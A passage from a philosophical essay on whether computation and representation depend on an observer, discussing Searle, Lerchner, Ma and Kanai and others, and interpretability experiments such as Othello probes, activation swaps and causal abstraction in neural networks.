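Mark Sprevak gives a different argument for the semantic view. An electronic calculator and one that uses marbles can perform the same calculation although their inputs and outputs have nothing physical in common. He thinks they count as equivalent because the voltages and the marbles represent the same things. Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View* defends Piccinini's mechanistic account against this argument. On that account, computation is the processing of strings of digits, and a digit is any state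 that the machine's parts treat uniformly. A voltage is itself a digit rather than a representation of one. Two machines perform the same computation if their digits and processors are organised in relevantly similar ways, whatever anyone uses the machines for. A chess computer and a program for predicting the stock market would therefore perform the same computation if they had the same internal organisation.

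Dewhurst accepts that nothing about the computation makes the two-input gate an AND gate or an OR gate. He thinks the label is a convenience for people. Shagrir points out in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) that this view may undermine the idea that different machines can compute the same thing. Fresco and colleagues make a similar objection to a later version of Dewhurst's view, which identifies computations by the particular voltages involved. That version implies that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions. Comparing only organisation avoids that result, but then a gate used for AND and another used for OR can have the same organisation, with high in one corresponding to low in the other.

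The problem is smaller in a whole circuit. If one gate gives a high output only for two high inputs and its neighbour gives a high output for either, no uniform relabelling of the circuit's voltages will make them gates of the same kind. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) discusses a comparison with the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Exchanging them leaves their structural relations unchanged, yet mathematicians still count two numbers. An engineer can likewise tell two voltages apart with a meter even if structure alone doesn't determine which of them is 1.

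Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact about which of several functions a device computes. They don't regard this as a defect, and suggest that brains may exploit it by using one group of neurons for several tasks. It also doesn't revive Putnam's argument about the rock, because the list of physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis that experiments can refute, and only the choice of labels remains open. Curtis-Trudel prefers to say that a machine has a single computational identity relative to each scheme of labels. On both views, an engineer can be wrong about a gate. For example, she would be wrong to say that the gate in the table computes "one or the other but not both", because no uniform labelling of its two voltages makes that true.

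### Content explained by computation

The semantic view threatens to become circular when combined with a theory that explains content by computation. Shea's robot stores its own position as r and the charger's position as t, and moves until t − r is zero. According to Shea, r represents position partly because of its role in this algorithm. But if r and t stood for the logarithms of distances, the same circuit would be dividing one distance by the other and stopping when the ratio was 1. Whether the circuit subtracts or divides therefore depends on what r and t represent. If what they represent also depends on whether it subtracts or divides, nothing determines either the operation or the content.

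One solution is to describe the algorithm without naming a mathematical function. The wheels turn as long as two voltages differ, in a direction that reduces the difference. An engineer can establish this, and measure whether the voltage r rises in proportion to distance or to its logarithm, without first assuming what r represents. Those facts, together with the robot's history of reaching the charger, can then determine what r represents, which in turn determines whether to call the process subtraction or division.

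Shagrir can accept this, because he thinks a physical system can implement an automaton without having any content. He reserves the word "computation" for something more. Dewhurst would call the uninterpreted process a computation, so in the robot's case they disagree partly about the word. Jerry Fodor avoided the circle differently. He said there is "no computation without representation", but he explained representation by laws about what causes a state, not by what the state computes.

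Dewhurst also objects that a semantic account would make computation relative to an observer, because he thinks a machine's states represent things only relative to an outside observer. His evidence is Dennett's drinks machine, in which the same internal state stands for one coin in the United States and another in Panama. But the machine's location and the coins people put into it are ordinary facts about its surroundings. The example shows that content can depend on things outside a machine, but not that it depends on someone's interpretation.

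*From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) uses the indeterminacy to answer arguments like Schweizer's that content makes no difference to what a program does. It argues that one physical state can realise several formal systems at once, so content could be causally relevant even if the computation is insensitive to it. This account still has to explain how content could matter in the gate, whose output voltage is the same whether its inputs mean contact, no contact or nothing at all.

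## Whether computation needs a mind to interpret it

The two-input gate computes AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as 1. Most of the philosophers who disagree about what the gate computes still think it would compute something if nobody labeled its voltages. John Searle denied this in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), an address to the American Philosophical Association.

### Pigeons and carburetors

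Searle compared computers with carburetors. A carburetor can be made of brass or steel, but it must have a particular physical effect, so nobody says that one could be made of pigeons. Cognitive scientists do say that a computer could be made of trained pigeons, water pipes, or cats that pull gates open, because it needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle inferred that syntax, meaning symbols and the rules for handling them, exists only relative to someone who treats physical states as symbols. In his view, this means syntax is not a physical feature like mass, and it also differs from the pumping of a heart, which happens whatever anyone thinks.

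Searle expected the kind of reply that Chalmers later developed. He thought a stricter definition of computation, which might require causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude his example of a wall that runs WordStar. His main point would still stand, he thought, because the states would be symbols only for an observer. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he presented this point as an extension of his Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any of it. He had used that argument to show that symbols alone don't produce meaning, and he now added that a system's physical properties aren't enough to make its states symbols. He allowed that someone might yet find a clear sense in which brains are intrinsically computers.

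Searle is right that pigeons and transistors have no material or characteristic physical effect in common, but it doesn't follow that an observer makes them computers. Bacteria in a dish and neutrons in a chain reaction can both multiply exponentially. They have little else in common, and the neutrons would multiply this way without an observer. A property can therefore occur in very different materials without depending on an observer, and the comparison with carburetors doesn't rule out that computation is such a property.

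### Encoders and decoders

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, holds a related view about programming. He argues that uninterpreted patterns of bits are plentiful and boring, and that they matter only because of what people take them to mean. Suppose programmers call the contents of one half of a computer's memory the program and the contents of the other half the data. Changing either half can change what the machine does. Cantwell Smith thinks it is a matter of interpretation whether someone has run the same program on new data or a new program on the same data.

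An engineer could often tell program from data by checking which one selects the processor's next operation, though the distinction is less clear when the data are themselves a program that the first program runs. Even if computation requires meaning, it requires a mind only if meaning requires one. On Shea's account, a number stored in a robot can represent the robot's position even if nobody reads it.

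In *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon make interpretation part of the definition of computing. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) gives the example of a user who doesn't know the binary sum 01 + 10. The user encodes the two numbers as physical states of a device, lets the device run, and decodes its final state as 11. The theory defines computing as the use of a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process, so computing requires a "computational entity" that does the encoding and decoding. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) adds that this entity owns the computation, and that the choice of code is arbitrary, since one could swap all the 0s and 1s.

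Horsman and her co-authors insist that whether something encodes and decodes is an objective fact, and that the thing doing so need not intend to compute. This makes their requirement weaker than Searle's. Suppose a space probe loses radio contact with Earth. Its sensors send voltages to a computer, which works out a course correction, and valves fire the thrusters. If the sensors and valves count as an encoder and a decoder, the probe can compute without a mind. If only people count, the probe stops computing when the radio fails, although nothing that guides it has changed. That is as hard to believe as the idea that a machine stops playing chess when someone destroys a distant decryption key.

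*When does a control system compute?* (2026) applies the theory to control systems and distinguishes a computer, which engineers build to behave in a particular way, from a natural system that scientists only model. The probe is clearly engineered, but a brain is not, so anyone who thinks brains compute has to identify what does the encoding.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a much stronger claim, that computation requires a conscious being. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026) gives his own views, not necessarily the company's. He argues against the idea that running the right program could make a machine conscious, but most of his premises concern computation in general.

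He begins with the usual definition of implementation. A physical state p changes into p′ according to the laws of nature, while an abstract computation goes from A to A′ according to its rules. The system implements the computation if a mapping f connects the two at both ends:

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

When a calculator adds 2 and 3, p is the arrangement of voltages that stands for the two numbers, A is the pair of numbers, p′ is the later arrangement that produces the display, and A′ is 5.

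Lerchner then says that A and A′ are concepts. He describes a concept as a physiological state that an animal forms by extracting what many of its experiences have in common. A person, for example, forms the concept of red by seeing red things. A program can sort data into clusters, but Lerchner regards the centre of a cluster as only a compressed address, because no experience of red unites the cluster's members.

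The premise that every abstract state is a state of somebody's body is hard to accept as an account of computation. If it were true, a large chip would have nothing to implement most of the time, because it goes through combinations of bits that nobody has ever thought about. Lerchner could answer that the chip's designers need only the concepts of a digit and a rule. But the rule then determines many states that nobody has a concept of, and it is unclear why those states have to exist in anyone's head.

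Lerchner's next premise distinguishes a stable physical state from the symbol assigned to it, which people often confuse. A transistor circuit may settle at 5 volts and stay there despite small disturbances. He calls this discretisation and accepts it as ordinary physics. Assigning that state to the symbol 1 is what he calls alphabetisation, and he thinks only an experiencing agent, the "mapmaker", can do it. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner applies this to neural networks too, because computers store activations as numbers in a format with finitely many values. He also applies it to analogue devices such as clocks, whose hands indicate three o'clock only because people have given that meaning to their angle.

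The clock is a good example of derived intentionality, but the two voltages are not. Engineers design digital gates so that small differences in input make almost no difference to the output. The difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts therefore tends to disappear at the next gate, whatever anyone thinks about it. People choose to call this range of voltages "1", but the circuit's construction makes the voltages within it equivalent.

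Lerchner also argues that only the vehicle, the physical state, has causal effects in a computer. A gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do the same if the symbol referred to nothing. He concludes that functionalists have the order of explanation backwards. In his view, physics gives rise to consciousness, and conscious beings form concepts and then create computation by assigning symbols to them. Because computation presupposes consciousness, he argues, a program can't produce it.

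### What this means for representation

The claim that concepts consist partly of experience matters mainly to Lerchner's conclusion about consciousness. Someone can reject it and still ask whether a machine's states stand for anything. His colleagues don't all share his approach to consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), several of whom are also at Google DeepMind, leave open which level of description matters, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its environment. In their illustrative model, the credence that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They say this range shows how much the credence depends on the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

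Lerchner's premise about alphabetisation is relevant to representation. If a state is a symbol only because a mapmaker assigned it, it has only derived intentionality. The premise about vehicles is also relevant, but it closely resembles Schweizer's argument about programs, and the robot that misses its charger is a problem for both.

Lerchner concedes that a robot's sensors and actuators can solve the part of the "symbol grounding problem" that concerns reference, because they connect internal symbols to things outside the machine. He denies only that this connection gives the robot experience, or what he calls intrinsic sense-making. So his paper doesn't support the claim that AIs cannot represent anything. The concession is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the mapping from physical states to their meanings exists only in the mapmaker's mind, since the robot's sensors keep connecting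 its states to the world when nobody is thinking about them.

Lerchner's comparison with photosynthesis is also weaker when applied to representation. A graphics processor that simulates a leaf makes no glucose, and he thinks a simulated brain would likewise have no experience. But a simulated calculator still gives correct sums, and a driver can follow a map on a screen as well as one on paper. Representation seems to be one of the things that a simulation can reproduce.

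### Labels, partitions and grain

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) accept that labels depend on an observer but deny that computation as a whole does. They distinguish three choices that go into identifying a computation.

| Choice | Example | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Calling a high voltage 1, or calling a series of voltages a melody | The observer |
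| Partition | Where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions to consider | A theory, which experiments can count against |
| Grain | Whether to describe separate states or group them together | The system's responses, given a partition and a criterion |

Ma and Kanai use this scheme to answer Lerchner's example of a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. The series is a melody under one key, the same melody backwards under another, and a stream of stock prices under a third. They agree that the series itself gives no reason to prefer one key, but a computing mechanism is more than one series of states. If an engineer changes the third voltage, a device that replays a recording will carry on as before, while one that calculates each voltage from the last will produce different voltages from then on. This difference between the devices remains however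 the voltages are labelled.

Lerchner could reply that choosing which interventions to consider is already a way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that a partition, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system, because it may lead someone to predict effects that don't occur.

For the choice of grain, one criterion they mention is Erik Hoel's effective information, which measures how much setting a system's present state reveals about its next state. Suppose a device has four states. From each of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it stays where it is. An engineer sets each state equally often. Setting one of the first three reduces the possible next states from four to three, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Setting the fourth leaves only one possibility, which is worth 2 bits. The average is

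(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

Grouping the first three states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. If the engineer sets them equally often, each setting carries 1 bit of information. The coarser description is more informative, so by this criterion it is the right one, regardless of what anyone calls the states.

Ma and Kanai propose two criteria for a computational property that could matter to consciousness. It must stay the same under any renaming of variables that doesn't change the system's behaviour, just as a triangle's angles stay the same under a swap of the x and y axes. It must also belong to a system whose variables affect one another and respond in characteristic ways when someone alters them. By the first criterion, "this gate computes AND" is not an intrinsic fact, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns AND into OR. But under either labelling,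 one output voltage occurs for only one of the four pairs of inputs.

A Hopfield network, whose units push one another toward stored patterns, meets both criteria. After a slight disturbance to a unit, the network returns to its pattern, but a disturbance that takes it past a boundary sends it to another pattern. A lookup table that gives the same outputs fails the second criterion because it doesn't recover this way when someone alters its internal states. Ma and Kanai also say that a standard transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, falls short from one session to the next, because its activations are temporary and anything that lasts is in its fixed weights, its stored text or an external memory.

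These verdicts don't show that lookup tables and transformers fail to compute. Programmers have long used tables to find sines and logarithms, and changing an entry changes the answer. An adder also computes without remembering its last sum. The verdict on transformers also depends on what counts as part of the system. During a conversation, each piece of text the model produces becomes part of its next input. If that text is part of the system, the system's parts do influence one another over time.

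### Bishop and Nasuto's reply

Mark Bishop and S. J. Nasuto argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that focusing on mechanisms still leaves the need for a mapmaker, someone who decides what counts as a state, where the system ends, and which physical changes correspond to steps of the computation. They think natural selection can't settle these choices, because it favours mechanisms that help an organism survive without fixing a unique computational description of them.

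The device with four states supports part of their case. The coarser description scored higher because the engineer set its two states equally often. If she sets the four original states equally often instead, the combined state comes up three-quarters of the time, and the coarser description is worth

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits

That equals the value of the finer description. The device's behaviour therefore doesn't determine a grain until someone has decided how to weight the interventions. Ma and Kanai concede something close to this. They claim only that the system determines the grain *after* a suitable partition, set of interventions and criterion are in place, and they offer no principle by which the system itself could determine these.

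But the concession is about which description to prefer. Both descriptions are true, and an engineer who said the fourth state usually leads to the first would be wrong under either. People can choose to describe a forest tree by tree or as a whole, and both descriptions can be accurate. If the same is true of computation, there may be no single answer to what a machine computes, but each answer can still be a fact about the machine.

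Bishop and Nasuto have another argument, which doesn't depend on grain. Two physically different systems can have the same causal organisation, so "the right organisation" picks out an abstract type, and they say that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. This would prove too much, because it would apply equally to "storm", "mammal" and "living thing", which are also types whose members differ physically. Bishop and Nasuto's own account of consciousness relies on such a type. They think a conscious system must have a metabolism whose processes produce and maintain one another, and they allow that something artificial might have one. If a system can belong to that type without anyone deciding that it does, the same can be true of a type of computing mechanism.

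Neuroscience has a similar dispute. *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, which defends the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accepts that scientists may use computational models to study brains but objects to the further claim that neural systems literally compute. *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan* accuses Egan of confusing such a model with the system it describes, and notes that she denies it. This objection applies to anyone who infers that a system computes from a successful model alone, because a computer can also model a falling stone. It is weaker when researchers alter a mechanism's internal states and find that its output changes as the proposed computation requires.

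### Metabolism and memory cells

Lerchner has to explain where mapmakers get their own categories, since otherwise each mapmaker would need another mapmaker to supply them. He answers that an organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into separate states, without the organism choosing where the divisions fall.

This may well be true, but it means that a physical system can sort things without anyone interpreting it. A memory cell in a computer also settles into one of two states from a range of voltages, and the gates connected to it respond differently to each. Engineers chose the ranges, which explains how the cell came to work that way, but the cell doesn't depend on the engineers now, just as a dam can hold back water after its designers have died.

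Lerchner could say that the organism, unlike the memory cell, has experiences. If he means that every organism with a metabolism has them, he would need a separate argument that bacteria are conscious. If he means that only some do, then the others sort their surroundings without experience, and the memory cell's lack of experience doesn't show that it can't do the same.

Bishop and Nasuto give a better reason for treating the two cases differently: an organism has something at stake. Hunger matters to an animal because it will die if it doesn't eat. They also describe a robot that Nasuto and his colleagues connected to living rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back commands, but the system showed no evidence of understanding or independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that nerve tissue is not enough without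 the metabolism of a whole organism. However, the robot also lacked most of a rat's brain and almost everything a rat learns during its life, so the experiment can't show which of these absences explains the result.

A stake in survival could help explain representation because it provides a standard of error. An organism that treats poison as food has made an error by a standard no observer imposed. But a stake in survival may not be the only source of such a standard. If Shea is right, feedback can give a trained machine a task at which it succeeds or fails, although nothing that happens to the machine matters to it. And Dretske's ocean bacteria do have a stake in survival, but that doesn't determine whether their magnets represent safe water or the magnetic field.

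### Computation and digestion

If the need to choose variables and boundaries were enough to make a process observer-relative, digestion would be observer-relative too. A physiologist has to decide whether digestion begins in the mouth or the stomach, and whether gut bacteria are part of the digestive system. She can describe digestion by following single enzymes or whole meals. Yet food breaks down in the stomachs of animals that nobody has studied. Ma and Kanai make the same point about the heart, which scientists can describe as a pump, a source of hormones or an electrical oscillator without creating any of these features.

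Searle would answer that computation, unlike digestion, has no characteristic physical effect. Digestion turns proteins into amino acids, which a chemist can collect. But the corresponding effect of a computing mechanism is the way its outputs depend on its inputs and internal states. An engineer can test this dependence as thoroughly as the chemist tests for amino acids, and she can discover that she was wrong about it.

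Still, once the physiologist has decided what to count as part of digestion, she doesn't also have to choose between two equally good names for what happens to the protein. The engineer can know everything about how a gate responds to its inputs and still have to choose which voltage to call 1 before she can say that it computes AND. The name of the function is therefore more observer-relative than digestion is, but the way the gate's output depends on its inputs is not.

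## What experiments show about representations inside neural networks

Describing a language model involves far more choices than labelling a gate's two voltages, because each layer has thousands of activations and nobody designed any of them to stand for anything. But researchers can read and change every activation, so they can test their descriptions. They train small models to predict facts from the activations, change activations and observe the effect on the output, and try to match parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm.

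### Reading a board off the activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, works like a single unit of a network. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and answers "yes" if the total is positive:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b > 0

Researchers set the probe's weights using examples whose answers they know, then test the probe on new examples. If it usually gets these right, the activations carry information about the fact.

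In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on about 20 million computer-generated games of Othello. Each game was a list of the squares where players had put discs, and the network had to predict the next move. They did not give it the rules or an image of the board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% before training.

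Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A square's state is not obvious from the list of moves, because one move can change the colour of many discs. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified only about 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly a quarter of them when applied to an untrained network, and linear probes misclassified a fifth or more even on the trained one.

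The comparison with the untrained network matters because the list of moves already determines the board. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from any activations that preserve the list, as a person could with pencil and paper. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check: training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it learns those too, its success with the real labels may also be due to memorisation.

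The result of a probe also depends on which variable researchers look for. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well on the Othello network if they sort discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if the statements "it belongs to the player about to move" and "black is about to move" are both true or both false, and no weighted sum of the two can express that rule. Researchers who looked only for black and white could therefore have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't store the board in a linear form.

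Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta trained on text. The plotted predictions formed a recognisable map of the world. But on Shea's account, a match in structure between a network's states and the world gives those states content only if the network's processing is sensitive to the match, and a probe cannot show that it is.

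### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering that information inside the network. Li and colleagues changed the Othello network's activations until their probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the remaining layers run. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Its predictions of legal moves on that board were wrong for roughly 0.1 squares on average, compared with about 2.7 without the change to the activations. The method worked even for boards that cannot arise in a legal game, so the network was not simply reproducing games from its training.

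In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments of this kind on much larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They began by measuring how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer's activations, from which the model calculates its output:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations in this layer)

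The average covers a thousand texts and includes both immediate effects and effects later in a text. It gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, which is a pattern of increases and decreases in the activations that tends to make the model produce that word, either immediately or later.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was strongly present in the model's middle layers, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required an unstated step like this, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

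The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the direction for "ant" works only because it overlaps with the direction for "6". Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. The same swap of France for China could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

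The experiments with foreign languages show that reading a fact off a model's activations is not enough to establish that the model uses what was read in a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the language's name was about equally easy to read from the activations in every task, but changing it affected the output in only some of them. To continue the passage, the model must have relied on information about the language elsewhere in its activations.

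Even the activations that a probe uses may contribute little to a particular answer. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, the researchers built a probe for the missing concept and split it into a part along the word directions, which accounted for about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the smaller part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger part did so in 28%, or in 6% when the researchers also held the relevant word directions fixed.

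Most of this evidence comes from a company's tests of its own models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. However, Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, as reported in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A successful swap shows that a state affects what the network does, but not what algorithm the rest of the network runs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. An algorithm that meets this condition is a causal abstraction of the network, because it leaves out detail but gets the causes and effects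 right.

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is to look at two pairs of items and say "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. An obvious algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second does (B₂), and finally compares the two results. In their hand-built network, the items are numbers and the first layer has four units:

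h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The activations h₁ and h₂ are equal only if the first pair matches, so these two units together correspond to B₁. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂. To test this, one can run the network on two inputs and copy h₃ and h₄ from the second run into the first.

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | First pair | Second pair | Algorithm's answer |
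|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | match | no match | no |
| 1, 4, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | no match | match | no |
| First input, with h₃ and h₄ from the second | 0, 0, 0, 0 | match | match | yes |

This is called an interchange intervention. Both original answers are "no", so a network that says "yes" after the exchange cannot have copied the answer from the second run. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

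accuracy = exchanges after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all exchanges

If the network gives the algorithm's answer after 190 of 200 exchanges, the accuracy is 95%. With two equally common answers, guessing gives about 50%.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task and could not match separate groups of units to B₁ and B₂. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes. For example, suppose two units have activations u and v, and the network stores one fact in u + v and another in u − v. Neither unit corresponds to either fact, but an experimenter who uses the sum and the difference as variables can change one fact without changing the other.

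An alignment map is a rule for translating activations into new variables like these. Researchers usually train the map, adjusting it until exchanges of the new variables make the network answer as the algorithm predicts. They then measure its accuracy on other inputs.

### Any network, any algorithm

Most researchers have allowed only linear alignment maps, such as rotations. The theory doesn't require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that restriction. They allowed any map that translates each layer's activations into an equal number of new variables and can be reversed without loss. They then proved that every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

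- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

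Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are fairly mild. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof works because the map can, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself. No two inputs produce the same activations, so the activations in any layer identify the input. The map can therefore compute from them the value the algorithm's variable would have, put that value in one place, and keep everything else required in the spare variables. If someone changes the value, the reversed map must turn the new combination back into activations. It can produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, because the third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

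The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia, a set of small language models, and a task called indirect object identification. In this task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm outputs B in the first case and A in the second.

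With a reversible eight-layer neural network as the alignment map, the accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the experiments cover a case that the proof doesn't. The method also worked, though less well, on fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learned the task.

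Training affected how simple the map could be. The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

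This extends Putnam's argument about the rock to interventions. Putnam's mapping covered only what the rock actually did, but the maps Sutter and colleagues describe also give the right results when someone changes the variables. These maps violate Chalmers's condition that each part of the computation must have its own physical region, because they can mix all the activations in a layer. But a strict version of that condition would also exclude the network that needed a rotation, even though that network had learned its task, so a useful restriction has to allow some mixing but not all of it.

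### Which maps to allow

One proposal is to use only linear maps, because each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so the next layer can easily use a variable that a weighted sum recovers. But networks are not guaranteed to store everything this way. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored a symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern and its identity in the direction, which a linear map cannot separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a language model with ordinary training stores a variable of this sort non-linearly. In some of the tests by Sutter and colleagues, the accuracy with a linear map exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so some of the measured accuracy can come from the map itself, even when it is linear.

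Another proposal is to allow complex maps but penalise them. This resembles Aaronson's reply about the waterfall, where the translator computed the chess moves. An eight-layer map that makes a random network appear to identify names probably does most of the identifying. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Researchers had the same dispute about probes. Some proposed measuring the length of the shortest message that describes both the probe and its remaining errors, but researchers never agreed on a standard. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

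One could also require a map to work in new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on texts with one set of names and tested it on ones with other names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model tracks who gave what to whom.

In their reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a very strange map shows that a network implements an algorithm, because anyone who had the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that some of these implementations explain nothing. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the results. If she uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided that she can tell the arrows apart. A good explanation predicts this, unlike a map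 that fits only shapes and faces. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that the variables they had located in language models helped predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

They also remark that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn. That seems true of only one algorithm, which copies the first item and for which the maps' accuracy stayed near 50%. For the others, training produced accurate maps that also worked on new examples with familiar names. Requiring that a map generalise is therefore too vague. A better requirement is that the map should keep working wherever the network does. If a trained model handles new names correctly and the map fails on them, the map does not capture how the model handles them. A random network that cannot do the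 task has no ability for the algorithm to explain.

Even with sensible maps, more than one algorithm may fit a network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Some of these multiple matches are harmless, since a coarse description and a detailed one can both be true. They are more serious when the algorithms imply different accounts of what the network tracks.

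Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the matching task that raises this problem. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out from D₁ and D₂, which are equal exactly when it does. Under that translation, the circuit implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. However, imitating a change to B₁ alone requires rewiring D₂ as well as setting D₁. Most people would say that this circuit never represents whether the second pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard share that intuition, but they think it concerns what makes a good explanation, not what the circuit implements.

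### Orbits and streets

Researchers have also used new cases to test whether a network has learned the law or map behind its training data. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets that do not exist, and the networks did much worse when they had to handle detours.

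Vafa and colleagues turned to planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton explained the path by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A network that predicts orbits might have learned either. To find out which, the researchers gave a trained network a small amount of data on a related task, such as predicting forces, and examined how it extrapolated. The network predicted orbits very accurately, but its predictions about forces followed a nonsensical formula. Models that did better on these kinds of tests also learned new tasks better when those tasks relied on the same law.

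*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted even for a network the size of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) with 20 billion tokens of training data. The network did learn a Newtonian model after three changes to the way it learns. One change limited how much of the past the network could use. It learned to fit curves, as Kepler did, when given a long stretch of the past, but learned to use forces when given a short one. This makes sense because fitting an ellipse requires a good part of the path, while Newton's law requires only a planet's present position and velocity.

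So the 2025 result doesn't show that networks of this type cannot learn physical laws, or that the first network represented nothing. A network that tracks ellipses may still represent where a planet is and where it will be next, even if none of its states stands for a force. It is more useful here to ask which features of the world a network's states track than whether it has "a world model", which is too coarse a question.

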